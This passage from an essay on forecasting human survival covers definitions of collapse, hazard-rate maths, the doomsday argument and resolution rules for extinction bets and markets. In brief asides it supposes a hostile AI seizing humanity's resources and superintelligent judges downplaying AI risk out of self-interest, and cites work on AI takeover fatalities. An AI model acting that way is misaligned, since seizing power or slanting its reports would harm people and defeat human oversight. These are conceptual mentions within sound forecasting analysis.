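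This follows from how much importance longtermists give to the far future. If humanity could otherwise flourish for a million years, a thousand-year dark age would take up a thousandth of that time, while a permanent collapse would take up nearly all of it and be almost as great a loss as extinction. Suppose that, on the earlier scale where extinction is worth 0 and our present prospects are worth 100, a permanent collapse is also worth 0 and a delay loses no value. A collapse with a 90% chance of full recovery is then worth 90, so it isn't an existential catastrophe by Greaves's test with α at one half. It would be one only if the chance of recovery were below 50%. Someone who gives more weight to the people alive at the time could reasonably reject this calculation, because billions of them might die in a collapse counted here as a modest loss.

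People usually expect recovery because survivors would have books, tools, scrap metal and domesticated crops, and would know that things like vaccines are possible. Societies have also recovered before. In Tainter's chronology, order began to return to Egypt fifty years after the Old Kingdom collapsed in 2181 BC, while China took about 550 years to reunify. But after a collapse in Mesopotamia between the seventh and tenth centuries AD, nomads were the main users of its heartland until modern times.

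These precedents don't show much about a global collapse, because people elsewhere went on farming, writing and trading, and could bring those skills back. After a worldwide collapse there would be no such neighbours. Earlier generations would also have burned the most accessible coal and mined the richest ores, and each failed attempt at rebuilding would use up more. Even if recovery had a 90% chance each time, the chance of recovering from five collapses in a row would be only 59%.

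People who disagree about these chances may not mean the same thing by "recovery". *How long until recovery after collapse* points out that the time needed depends on how complex the society was, how much it lost and which level it has to regain. It distinguishes three transitions: from foraging to early farming, from early farming to a pre-industrial society, and from there to industry. The survivors in future A can already feed themselves, but they are few. Their population would take about 580 years to reach a million if it grew by 1% a year, and about 5,800 years at 0.1%. A forecaster could be confident that they would one day have writing and towns again, but very unsure that they would ever build another power station.

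### Setting the floors

A usable definition of collapse needs four parts: a few indicators, a floor for each, the time they must stay below it, and the form of recovery that cancels the collapse. The first draft might look like this:

| Indicator | Floor |
|---|---|
| Basic needs | most people have enough food, clean water and shelter |
| Manufacture | people can make antibiotics and electric motors from raw materials |
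| Knowledge | most adults can read |
| Exchange | goods regularly travel between continents |

In this draft, civilisation collapses if at least three of the four indicators are below their floors worldwide for 25 years in a row. It recovers if all four are back above their floors for 25 years, provided this happens within 500 years. The numbers are only illustrations.

The draft wrongly implies that civilisation hasn't collapsed in future A. The 3,000 survivors can't make electric motors or ship goods between continents, but they can feed themselves and may have taught their children to read, so only two indicators are below their floors, and the draft requires three. Requiring two would fix this case but leave a less obvious fault. The survivors all have enough to eat partly because everyone else has died, and any indicator that measures a share of the living can improve during a disaster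 in this way. The forecaster should therefore add an indicator for deaths, such as whether famine, war or disease killed more than a tenth of the world's people within ten years.

The duration has to be long enough to exclude temporary shocks. A world war might stop trade between continents for five years, but few people would call that the end of civilisation. The recovery limit matters just as much. If the western Roman Empire were judged by its pottery alone, and regaining the old standard took 800 years, its fall would count as a collapse under a limit of 500 years but not under one of 1,000. There should also be a rule about what has to return. If the rule required the old institutions, the Maya would count as unrecovered even if their descendants were healthy and well fed, because they had no divine kings. It makes more sense to require the same abilities, whatever institutions provide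 them.

### When progress looks like collapse

It is easy to measure whether a quantity has fallen below a floor, but both improvements and disasters can cause such a fall. Suppose a forecaster defines collapse as energy use below half of today's level. If better machines let the people of 2100 do everything we do with 40% of the energy, their civilisation would count as collapsed although they had lost nothing. Forecasting studies often set thresholds for economic output or population, which have a similar problem. Measured output can fall when goods become almost free, and population can shrink because people choose small families. Archaeologists face this problem too, since oil jars would disappear from a harbour if merchants switched to barrels, even if the oil trade continued.

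Floors on abilities are safer if their wording allows for new ways of meeting the same need. In future B, farms produce nothing, hospitals are empty and no biological humans are left, which would count as a total collapse under a definition based on harvests, hospital beds or head counts. But uploads need electricity, secure computers and a way to repair damage, and a society that provides these for most of its members still meets their basic needs. Steel and his co-authors give Tuvalu as a present-day example of the same flexibility. The Pacific island state changed its constitution in 2023 to declare that it would continue to exist even if it lost its territory to climate change. Whether its society survived would depend on how its people lived elsewhere.

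If the floors are worded too flexibly, though, machines that had killed everyone could meet them by manufacturing and trading with one another. The forecaster has to decide first which beings count as survivors, and then apply the floors only to them. The word "people" in the floor for manufacture is also ambiguous in future C. Its inhabitants receive all the antibiotics they need, but AI systems make the drugs, and after a few generations perhaps no human knows how. Manufacture is below the floor if the floor requires human skill, but if people only need to be able to obtain the medicine, future C has a flourishing civilisation by every indicator in the table except, possibly, reading.

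## Turning the definition into a probability

Once a definition is settled, a forecaster can estimate the probability that humanity survives under it. The forecaster has to estimate the probabilities of destruction and transformation separately, because some definitions count both as the end of humanity and others count only destruction.

### The survival function and the hazard rate

The survival function, S(t), is the survival probability for a date t years from now. The hazard rate, h, is the probability per year that an entity which has lasted so far now ends. If the hazard rate never changes,

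S(t) = exp(−ht)

which is also the formula for premodern states whose risk of ending does not depend on their age. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the entity has a 90.5% chance of lasting a century and a 36.8% chance of lasting a millennium. Multiplying the rate by the number of years gives nearly the right answer for a century (a 10% chance of ending, when the true figure is 9.5%). Over a millennium it fails badly, because it makes the end certain when the chance is really 63%. Something that ended in year 200 can't end again in year 700.

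If the rate changes over time, the chance of survival depends only on its average over the period. A risk of 0.2% a year for fifty years, followed by fifty years of no risk, gives the same 90.5% chance as a steady 0.1% a year for a century.

A forecaster who is unsure of the rate should average the chances of survival under each possible rate, weighted by how likely that rate is. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% a year. The chance of lasting a century is 99% in the first case and 37% in the second, so the forecaster should report 68%. Applying the formula to the average of the two rates gives 60%, which is too low. If the century passes safely, the forecaster's confidence in the low rate should rise from 50% to about 73%, because a safe century is more likely when the rate is low.

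### Two events, one of which comes first

Destruction and transformation are competing outcomes, because a disaster that kills everyone in 2050 leaves nobody to transform in 2070. But a transformed humanity can still destroy itself, so the calculation needs a destruction rate for the time after transformation as well as before.

Call the destruction rate d and the transformation rate r, and assume that both are constant, that they are independent of each other, and that d is the same before and after transformation. After t years, the probabilities are:

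- Neither event has happened: exp(−(d + r)t)
- Destruction came first: d/(d + r) × (1 − exp(−(d + r)t))
- Transformation came first, whatever happened next: r/(d + r) × (1 − exp(−(d + r)t))
- Transformation came first and the successors still exist: exp(−dt) − exp(−(d + r)t)

The second and third formulas multiply the chance that at least one event has happened by each event's share of the total rate. In the last formula, exp(−dt) is the chance that no destruction has happened at all. Subtracting the chance that no transformation has happened either leaves the chance of transformation without destruction.

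If q is the share of transformed futures that the definition counts as survival, then

survival probability = exp(−(d + r)t) + q × [exp(−dt) − exp(−(d + r)t)]

Let d be 0.1% a year, r be 1% a year and t be 100 years. These rates are only an illustration, though the second is not wildly high. Karnofsky's chance of at least one in three that humans lose their central role by 2100 works out at about 0.5% a year. Out of 10,000 imaginary histories of the next century, the formulas give:

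| What happens within 100 years | Histories |
|---|---|
| Neither event | 3,329 |
| Destruction, with no transformation before it | 606 |
| Transformation, and the successors still exist at the end | 5,720 |
| Transformation, then destruction | 345 |

Forecasters using the same table can report different probabilities of survival. One who counts no transformed future as survival uses only the first row and reports 33%. One who counts every transformed future adds the third row and reports 90%, and one who counts half of them reports 62%.

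The 62% could mean two things. Perhaps half of the possible transformations would keep something the definition requires, such as consciousness. Then 62% is an ordinary probability, and people could learn which kind of transformation happened. Or perhaps the forecaster can't decide whether transformed beings are human, and has averaged 33% and 90%. Nobody could judge that forecast fairly, because they would have to pick a definition, and 62% is wrong under both. Such a forecaster would do better to publish the 33% and the 90% instead.

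The choice matters less for short periods. Over ten years, the lowest and highest figures would be 90% and 99%. Over a thousand years, they would be about 0.002% and 37%, so a forecast for the year 3000 is almost worthless unless the forecaster specifies which transformations count.

### Treating transformation as missing data

In a medical trial, some patients move away before the end. Statisticians call this censoring, and they usually handle it by assuming that the patients who left would have had the same risk as those who stayed. Treating histories in which humanity transforms itself the same way, by dropping each one from the count at the moment of transformation, would require assuming that they would have had the same risk as the histories that remain.

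This method divides the number of destructions each year by the number of histories still untransformed, which always gives about 0.1%. Compounded over a hundred years, that comes to a 9.5% chance of destruction. But only 606 of the 10,000 histories, or 6.1%, end in destruction before any transformation. The estimate is too high because the method fills in the later years of the transformed histories as though humanity had stayed as it was and still faced the old risk, even though we know what happened in those histories.

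Neither figure is wrong in itself:

- 6.1% is the chance that a disaster ends humanity while it is still in its present form.
- 9.5% is what the chance of destruction would be if transformation were impossible and the destruction rate stayed the same.

In this example, the chance of destruction at any time in the century, before or after transformation, is also 9.5% (606 plus 345 histories), but only because of the assumptions chosen. If transformed beings faced a destruction rate of 0.5% a year, the overall chance would be 21%, and if they were perfectly safe it would be 6.1%. The chance of destruction in a world without transformation would still be 9.5%.

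If governments banned the technologies that could transform us, d could change as well as r, so 9.5% is also not a forecast of what would happen under a ban. A ban could lower d, because the same AI systems might bring both destruction and transformation, or raise it, if those technologies would have protected people from something else.

### What 200,000 years of survival show

One obvious source for the rates is humanity's own history. *Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct, so we can't estimate the rate by counting cases, but our long record of survival rules out high rates. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use this record to set an upper limit on the risk from all natural causes together, including causes no one has thought of.

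Their method runs the survival formula backwards. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction had been one in 10,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been about two in a billion, so that rate is very hard to believe. They compare each possible rate with a tiny one, one in 100 million a year, under which survival was almost certain. A risk of one in 87,000 makes the record a tenth as probable as the tiny rate does, and a risk of one in 14,000 makes it a millionth as probable. They conclude that the true risk is likely to be below the first figure and almost guaranteed to be below the second. (This doesn't mean that there is a 10% chance of a risk above one in 87,000. That would also depend on how plausible high rates were to begin with.)

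The limits depend on when the record starts:

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk likely below | Yearly risk almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Emergence of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

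The first row implies a natural risk below about 0.11% over the next hundred years, and the last row implies a risk below about 0.01%. The tenfold difference comes entirely from what we choose to count as having survived. Even the second row requires deciding whether the Moroccan skull is similar enough to ours to count, because its braincase may be more primitive.

The first and last rows also measure different things. If *Homo sapiens* has been one species for 200,000 years, it has neither died out nor evolved into another species in that time, so its record sets an upper limit on the combined natural rate of destruction and transformation, d + r in the formulas above. The lineage from early *Homo* to us passed through at least one change of species. Using its two-million-year record means counting that change as survival, so the record limits only d. A forecaster who quotes one in 870,000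 therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that a descendant species counts as the same surviving entity.

Any species that studies its own history will find that it has survived so far, so our record of survival could understate the risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how large this bias could be. They assume that after a species appears, it must take some further step, such as developing language or writing, before it can study its history. If that step comes by chance at a constant rate, the bias is small. The strictest limit changes by a factor of about 1.2 and the others by less than two, however rare the step is. This is because, if extinction usually came within a thousand years, the few species that managed to study their history would be looking back on about a thousand years of survival, not 200,000.

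The bias becomes serious only if the step takes a fixed time. If no species could do science before its 200,000th year, we could learn nothing about the rate from our long record. They find this implausible, and point out that modern behaviour such as making art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. A process whose timing varies by over 100,000 years between places doesn't seem to take a fixed time.

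More importantly, the limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history, so they don't cover nuclear weapons or AI. If there was a one in three chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk in that year was more than four times the highest limit in the table. The historical record also provides no evidence about how likely deliberate transformation is. People in the Stone Age couldn't upload themselves, so the fact that they didn't is no evidence that people won't in the future.

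### When fossils count a change of name as a death

Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors also check their limits against the extinction rates of other mammals. The highest fossil estimate they cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about one in 560,000 a year. That is well within the limits based on *Homo sapiens* but above the limit of one in 870,000 based on the whole genus. Another estimate, based on the family trees of living mammals, is nearly eighty times lower, at 0.023. Other biologists have criticised the method behind the lower figure, but such gaps may also come partly from what each method counts as an extinction.

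*Closing the gap between palaeontological and neontological speciation and extinction rate estimates* (Silvestro, Warnock and colleagues, 2018) describes three ways a new species can arise. It can branch off while the old species survives. The old species can also split into two new ones and disappear, or gradually turn into one new species, which is extinction by transformation. Fossil counts include both the split and the gradual change as extinctions. A family tree of living species shows only the branching, so a lineage that gradually became a new species without branching looks like a single surviving species.

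The extinction rate from fossils is therefore the sum of three rates:

μ* = λβ + λₐ + μ

Here μ* is the rate at which named species disappear, λ is the rate at which lines branch, and β is the share of branchings in which the old species disappears. λₐ is the rate at which one species gradually replaces another along a single line, and μ is the rate at which lines die out, leaving no descendants. In one of their simulations, λ is 0.2, β is 0.7, and λₐ and μ are both 0.16. The fossil rate μ* is then (0.7 × 0.2) + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.46, nearly three times the rate at which lines die out.

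If those rates were per million years, a species would have a 37% chance of disappearing from the record within a million years, but only a 15% chance of dying out without descendants. Both figures are correct. The fossil rate is too high only if it is read as the rate at which species die out without descendants. For a forecaster asking whether a named species will still exist, the lower rate can greatly understate the chance that it will be gone. Silvestro and colleagues note that a family tree can yield an extinction rate of zero for a group in which one species after another has been replaced.

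They tested the idea on nine groups of plants and animals. The two kinds of rate differed significantly in six of them, by a factor of three to eighteen among the cats and their relatives. In four of the six, including whales and deer, the differences fitted the formula. Ferns fitted too once the model let rates vary over time, but corals never did, perhaps because coral species are hard to tell apart by shape. In the other three groups (bears, dogs and penguins) the two rates agreed, which suggests that new species there mostly budded off from old ones that survived. So there is no standard correction for converting a fossil rate into a rate of destruction for humans. The data also can't show exactly how many disappearances were gradual replacements and how many were splits.

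### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument starts from our own position in the sequence of human births, rather than from evidence about rates, such as fossils and track records. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of it first. Carter (2022) recalls presenting it in Cambridge about 40 years earlier, without publishing it. The philosopher John Leslie was the first to set it out clearly in print, in 1989, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott discovered a version independently.

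Bostrom introduces the doomsday argument in *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* with a row of a hundred numbered cubicles. Someone tosses a fair coin and puts a person in every cubicle if it lands heads, or in only the first ten if it lands tails. You wake up in a cubicle and find that it is number 7. Your number was certain to be 10 or below on tails but had only a 10% chance of being so on heads, so you should now be about 91% confident that the coin landed tails.

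In the human version, Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument* compares two hypotheses, that 200 billion humans will ever live or that 200 trillion will. Suppose ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and so on gives the smaller total a probability of 5%. If you reason as though you were a random human, the chance of having exactly your place in the order of births is one in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and one in 200 trillion on the second, so your place is a thousand times more probable if the total is small. Multiplying the original odds of 5 to 95 by a thousand gives 5,000 to 95, which raises the probability of the small total from 5% to about 98%. Bostrom's figures put the number of people born by the start of this century at about 60 billion, but the result is the same whether you are the 60 billionth human or the 110 billionth, so long as both totals are large enough to include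 you.

Leslie stressed that this shifts the probability but does not prove that the end is near. Someone who initially gave the small total a one in a million chance would end up giving it about one in a thousand.

Gott's version leaves out the starting probabilities. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) assumes only that you are a random intelligent observer. That gives a 95% chance that you are in the middle 95% of our species' history, in which case its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. If our species is 200,000 years old, that range is a total lifespan of 0.2 million to 8 million years. Bostrom thinks the unit should be births, because the population has grown so much. The range is then 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion more people. A steady population of 12 billion, living 80 years each, would reach the upper limit in only about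 16,000 years.

Bostrom rejects this version because it ignores everything else we know. Gott applied the rule to Stonehenge, and Bostrom imagines a terrorist who has packed explosives to blow it up that night. The terrorist shouldn't expect Stonehenge to last for centuries just because it has lasted so long. We also know a good deal about threats to humanity, so we can't leave that knowledge out when we estimate our own survival.

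### What "doom" would be the end of

The doomsday argument needs a reference class, the group of which you treat yourself as a random member. If the group is human beings, the conclusion is that there probably won't be vastly more human beings than there have been so far. Human births could end because everyone has died or because our descendants have become something else. Bostrom lists the second possibility among the argument's alternative conclusions, along with a much smaller future population.

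The table illustrates this with three futures. In the first, a disaster ends humanity after 200 billion births. In the second, humans become posthuman after 200 billion births, and 199.8 trillion posthumans follow. In the third, people remain human until 200 trillion have lived. The starting probabilities are made up, and the last two columns show the results of the same calculation as before.

| Future | Starting probability | If posthumans are in the class | If only humans are |
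|---|---|---|---|
| Early destruction | 5% | 98% | 10% |
| Early transformation | 45% | 1% | 90% |
| People stay human for a very long time | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |

Destruction is almost certain if the class includes posthumans. If it includes only humans, the class is even more likely to end, but nine times out of ten the cause is transformation. A forecaster who counts posthumans as survivors would therefore cut the survival probability from 95% to 2% in the first case, but only to 90% in the second. Both classes lower the probability of the third future, so the argument is better supported when it concerns huge numbers of people like us than when it concerns whether anyone will come after us.

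Leslie thought we could decide which descendants count as human according to what we want to know. We may include those with three arms or "godlike intelligence", or leave them out if we care only about two-armed people with minds like ours. He added that the choice hardly matters for the next few centuries, because he thought machines that people would call human were unlikely to appear in that time. Bostrom pointed out that many people who had studied the question expected such machines before 2050.

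*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends a similar freedom with an analogy. We could rank people by the latitude at which they were born instead of by their date of birth. A person belongs to many classes on this scale and can use their position to estimate the size of each. Getting different answers for different classes is no more worrying than finding that Scotland and Europe have different populations.

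That is a good answer when the classes end at different times, but Bostrom describes a case in which they end together. Suppose that people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does. You belong to both groups, and your position in each gives a different probability for the same event. The table has the same problem, because early destruction would end both classes at once, yet its probability is 98% using one class and 10% using the other. Bostrom adds that if any class were allowed, you could choose everyone born on or after the day you were born and conclude that the world is about to end.

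*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* treats this dependence as the biggest problem with the argument. If our descendants colonise the galaxy only after putting computers in their brains, and the computers disqualify them from the reference class, the argument may not make colonisation any less likely. The paper also questions why the unit should be a person rather than a community of people who discuss such arguments. Lacki (2021) reports in *The Noonday Argument* that there is no consensus on a single reference class.

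### Replies that deny the shift

Other critics think that the probabilities should not move at all. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* relies on what Bostrom calls the self-indication assumption, the assumption that your existence is evidence that many observers exist. A future with 200 trillion humans has a thousand times as many people you could be, which gives it a thousandfold advantage before you learn your place in the order of births. Learning your place cancels that advantage exactly, so the probability of the small total returns to 5%. This works whether or not the class includes posthumans, so on this reply, too, the choice of boundary doesn't affect the result.

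The assumption also implies that you should favour theories with more observers. A philosopher could tell physicists to stop testing two theories of the universe, because the one with a trillion times as many inhabitants was already almost certain to be true. Bostrom finds this unacceptable, and *Is Many Likelier than Few?* argues that the usual reasons for the assumption are either flawed or inconclusive. Bradley defends the doomsday argument in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, arguing that it needs no controversial assumptions about self-locating evidence.

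Bostrom's own reply, in *Observation Selection Theory*, is to sample observer-moments, which are brief stretches of an observer's life, instead of whole observers. He also allows different moments to have different reference classes. In his simplest example, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates a man with a black beard and a man with a white one, and on tails it creates only the black-bearded man. Each man spends an hour in the dark, not knowing the colour of his beard, and then an hour with the lights on.

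A man who now sees that his beard is black could put all these hours in one class. Hours in which a man knows his beard is black make up half of the class if the coin fell tails, and a quarter if it fell heads. He should then think tails twice as likely as heads. This is a small version of the doomsday argument, with tails as the smaller population. He could instead use a class that contains only the hours in which a man knows his beard is black. In that class his observation was certain whichever way the coin fell, so heads and tails remain equally likely.

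Bostrom doesn't require the second choice. Someone who accepts the conclusions of the doomsday argument and the stranger arguments related to it may keep a single class for everyone. But a class can't be so narrow that it contains only moments that feel exactly like yours. In a large enough universe, a few deluded observers would have any given experience, so with a class that narrow, no observation could favour one theory of the universe over another. Between these two extremes, people are free to choose. For example, a person who wonders today whether humanity will last need not share a class with an upload in 2090 who already knows what happened.

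## Writing a survival question that can be judged

Forecasters can't score a prediction unless they have written rules for deciding whether it came true. Forecasting sites call these rules resolution criteria. They are especially hard to write for questions about survival, because the people who apply them may be very different from those who wrote them, or there may be no one left to apply them.

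### How Metaculus defined "human"

The extinction question that jzima opened on Metaculus in November 2017 has a definition of "human" that other question writers have borrowed. An early copy of its text appears in NunoSempere's *Fixed typos* (2021), a set of corrections to a database of forecasts. Forecasters had to predict whether there would be "zero living humans on planet earth on January 1, 2100". Under the rules, a human is a biological creature that meets at least one of two conditions:

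- It descends from people of around the year 2000 through a chain of live births from mothers.
- It could mate with people of around the year 2000 and produce viable offspring.

A note adds that AIs, uploads and genetically engineered beings "of a different species brought up in artificial wombs" would not count. A Manifold market about extinction by 2030 copies this definition, but counts humans anywhere in the observable universe, provided that whoever runs Metaculus knows about them. The market's author probably copied this rule from Metaculus too, since it mentions the site.

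The word "or" between the two conditions leads to some odd results:

| Being | Chain of live births | Could have offspring with people of 2000 | Human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload or AI | not biological | not biological | no |
| Ordinary child from an artificial womb | no | yes | yes |
| Infertile person from an artificial womb | no | no | no |
| New engineered species from artificial wombs | no | no | no |
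| The same engineered species, born from mothers | yes | no | yes |
| Neanderthal grown from old DNA in an artificial womb | no | probably | probably |

Children engineered to have gills, a new set of chromosomes and no capacity for language would still be human if their mothers gave birth to them, but their genetically identical siblings from an artificial womb would not be. The inhabitants of future D also count as human, even after a million years, because they were all born in the ordinary way.

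The infertile person counts as human if "could mate" in the second condition applies to the kind of creature, but not if it applies to each individual. "Viable" is also looser than "fertile". A mule is viable but usually sterile, so a species that could have only sterile children with us would still meet the condition.

None of this matters if a disaster kills everyone, because there are then no borderline creatures to classify. The definition is also clear about uploads, so anyone could judge future B. Its problems begin with modified bodies, which the author may have had little reason to worry about in 2017.

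More detailed rules can make a survival question worse. *STAT 165 Final Project* (Bobick and Mackin, 2024), a student forecast of when the Earth's population will fall to 400 million, counts people with artificial hearts as human but excludes anyone who has a brain implant they can't live without or who has "interbred with other species". If Neanderthals were a separate species, a strict reading of the interbreeding rule would exclude most people in Europe and Asia today. The paper's simulation also classes the replacement of biological humans by cyborgs as an "AI catastrophe", so a future in which everyone happily chose such a brain implant would raise its estimate of that risk.

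### Leaving the verdict to people in 2100

Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100*, the market that counts voluntary non-biological successors as human, relies on later judgement. In 2100 its author plans to ask philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and superintelligences what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. The author said that if they had died by then, whoever ran the market should reproduce the poll as closely as possible.

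A later panel can judge cases nobody foresaw. It would know what uploads were like, for instance, while people writing a rule in 2023 have to guess. But the panel's standards may have changed. A panel of contented uploads might say that everyone had uploaded voluntarily, even if many readers in 2023 would have called the economic pressure to upload coercion. Superintelligences on the panel might also have an interest in saying that the risk from superintelligence had been low.

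*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also includes a judgement about consent in its definition of extinction. It defines extinction as every human in the universe being dead within 300 years of an AI takeover, and because of it. Uploading someone counts as death only if they didn't consent and wouldn't be fine with it on reflection. It isn't extinction if people make an informed decision to end humanity or to turn themselves into "very inhuman beings".

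Suppose everyone freely decides to have no more children and the last person dies in 2095. The Metaculus question would resolve as extinction, but this would not be extinction under Redwood's definition. Redwood's definition is closer to what most people fear, but the Metaculus question is much easier to judge because nobody has to work out what the dead would have accepted on reflection.

The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that AI will end the world, made a bet that combines a fixed rule with a judgement (Caplan, 2017). If "biological humans" are still alive on the Earth's surface at the start of 2030, the world has not ended. If there are none and the case is ambiguous, a third party decides, based mainly on what has happened to the resources in space that humanity could have used.

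Yudkowsky says in the terms that these resources are what he actually cares about. But if a hostile AI took all of them and kept fifty people in a park, Caplan would win. Yudkowsky accepted this because he thought Caplan cared about the presence of living people. A third party's judgement helps in the opposite case, where everyone has moved to pleasant colonies in space. The fixed rule doesn't settle that case, but a third party would presumably not say the world had ended.

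### When nobody can collect

The early Metaculus text includes a request to predict in good faith, because points won't be worth much after extinction and it would be practically impossible to check that nobody was left. Forecasters who care only about their scores have a reason to answer lower than they believe. Suppose a site penalises forecasters by the square of their error, and someone believes the chance of extinction is 10%. If humanity survives, answering 10% brings a penalty of 0.01, while answering 0% brings none. The penalty for answering 0% would be larger if humanity died out (1, against 0.81), but nobody would be left to impose it.

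This pressure to answer low is weak for a question about 2100, because few of today's forecasters will be alive then and still care about their points. For the same reason, they have little incentive to be accurate. The pressure is more serious for a market that ends in 2030.

The bias also depends on the definition. In the opening example, 5% of futures end in a disaster that kills everyone and 15% in universal uploading. Both count as extinction under the Metaculus rules, so an honest forecaster would answer 20%. But uploads could still collect winnings. A trader who cared only about money that someone could spend would ignore the futures that end in disaster and value a bet on extinction at 15/95, or about 16%. The market would therefore understate the chance of destruction but not of transformation.

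Caplan gets round the problem by having the optimist pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* reports that Greg Colbourn later accepted the same terms for $250. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€* describes a bet in which Colbourn must repay twice the stake, adjusted for inflation, if Colbourn or any heir is alive at the end of 2027. That condition is easy to check, but it only covers the survival of one family.

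Paying first lets both sides benefit, but it doesn't reveal much about their probabilities. Caplan describes his bet with Yudkowsky as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030 anyway. If the world ended, money in a savings account would be as worthless as an unpaid bet, so someone choosing between the two can ignore the chance of the end and compare returns. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan. The lender also has to trust the borrower to repay after thirteen years.

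Hanson suggested a stranger solution in *Refuge Markets*, on Overcoming Bias. Someone builds a refuge, perhaps in a mine, with food, power and room for eighty people, and sells tickets for thirty of the places. Each ticket covers a set period, and some are valid only after a particular event, such as a break in relations between the United States and Russia. A matching resort sells tickets on the same terms. If the price of refuge tickets rises more than the price of resort tickets, traders probably think the event would bring a disaster that the refuge could help people survive.

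Unlike a bet on extinction, a refuge ticket is most valuable just before the disaster. One reader objected that those in power would confiscate the tickets in such a crisis. Even if the owners kept them, the prices would not reflect the likelihood of futures B and C, because a place in a mine does not protect anyone from being gradually overruled by machines.

Another approach is a market that pays out only if humanity survives. In Manifold's *If humanity survives this century*, experts in 2100 will estimate how likely survival was at the start of 2024, giving their answer as a beta distribution. Traders bet on the distribution's two parameters, alpha and beta, which give it an average of alpha/(alpha + beta). Because the experts will already know that humanity survived, the rules subtract one from alpha to remove that evidence. For example, if the experts answered with an alpha of 3 and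 a beta of 1, the correction would lower the average from 75% to 2/3, or about 67%.

This removes the incentive to bet on survival just because only survivors get paid. But the correction treats survival as a single chance event, and the experts will know much more than whether it happened. They may have seen AI systems prove easy to control, or seen several near-disasters, and no fixed subtraction can remove what they learned from those. The market also doesn't define humanity.

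### Keeping the meaning fixed

Even an ordinary term such as "per capita" could change meaning before a question closes. In August 2026 MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others agreed the terms of the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, US real output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. Under the terms, "per capita" counts only humans, even if official statistics start to count AI systems as part of the population. If output rose by 30% while a population that included AIs rose by 50%, official output per person would fall by 13%. Without the clause, MacAskill's side could lose the bet even if the growth it predicted had happened.

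The bet also has rules for close calls and missing data. If growth is first reported as between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the government's third estimate. If the government stops publishing the figures, a neutral arbiter decides. Later revisions can't reopen a settled bet. Writers of survival questions could use all of these rules, for example by requiring a second count when the first is close to the minimum population.

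Stating a rule's purpose next to the rule also helps guard against drift. Caplan and Yudkowsky did this for inflation, explaining that Caplan should get back about twice the original stake, whatever happened to the official index. A judge in 2100 will find it easier to apply an old rule sensibly if its author explained its purpose.

Titles cause a simpler problem, because many readers never see the rules. The Metaculus question is now titled "Will humans go extinct before 2100?", but under the wording NunoSempere copied, it would resolve as extinction if everyone had moved to Mars. It would not resolve as extinction if everyone died in 2060 and machines grew new humans from stored DNA in 2090, as long as they could have had children with people from 2000. "Doom" is even less informative. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use it for literal human extinction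 and others include the collapse of civilisation. Fewer readers will misunderstand a title such as "Will at least 1,000 biological humans be alive in 2100?", although it is duller.

### What the rules need to include

A question writer can work through the choices in this order:

1. Name the entity, such as biological humans. "Humanity" alone isn't enough.
2. Give the persistence criterion. If it limits genetic change, publish the limit and the starting population.
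3. List which successors count, including uploads, modified people and AI systems designed from scratch.
4. Set a minimum number. With a minimum of one, a single undiscovered hermit could make the verdict wrong. The Metaculus population question, with its threshold of 5,000, avoids that.
5. Give an exact date, and say whether people living away from Earth count.
6. Decide how long a condition must last. A head count needs only a date, but a loss of power should last for years before it counts, because people might recover from a brief one.
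7. Name a judge, with replacements, and allow time to gather evidence. Metaculus schedules its verdict on the population question for six months after the closing date.
8. Decide some borderline cases in advance and publish the answers. A future judge can then compare a new case with these examples.

The terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* are a useful model for the seventh step. Karnofsky wins if world output in any year up to 2044 is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Caplan decides what is plausible, even though he is a party to the bet, and he has named three backup judges in order of priority. He must also count production that official statistics leave out, such as factories that AI systems build in space for their own purposes. This works because Karnofsky trusts Caplan. Strangers reading a public forecast would have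 less reason to trust a judge who is also a party, so a survival question needs judges with no stake in the answer.

### Three questions instead of one

A question about "extinction or disempowerment" combines outcomes that need different evidence, and so does one that quietly counts uploads as dead. It is better to ask separately about biological humans, human-derived minds, and who holds power. Here is a draft for noon Greenwich time on 1 January 2100, covering people anywhere in space:

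- *Will at least 1,000 biological humans be alive?* A biological human has a living body, a brain made mostly of living tissue, and a genome within a published distance of those of people alive in 2026. The manner of birth doesn't matter. Artificial organs and brain implants are allowed.
- *Will at least 1,000 human-derived minds be active?* These are the minds of biological descendants of people alive in 2026, however altered, and uploads made from the brains of such people. They must be able to reason and use language. All copies of one person count as one, and a stored copy that hasn't run for a year doesn't count. AI systems designed from scratch don't count either, even if they learned from human writing.
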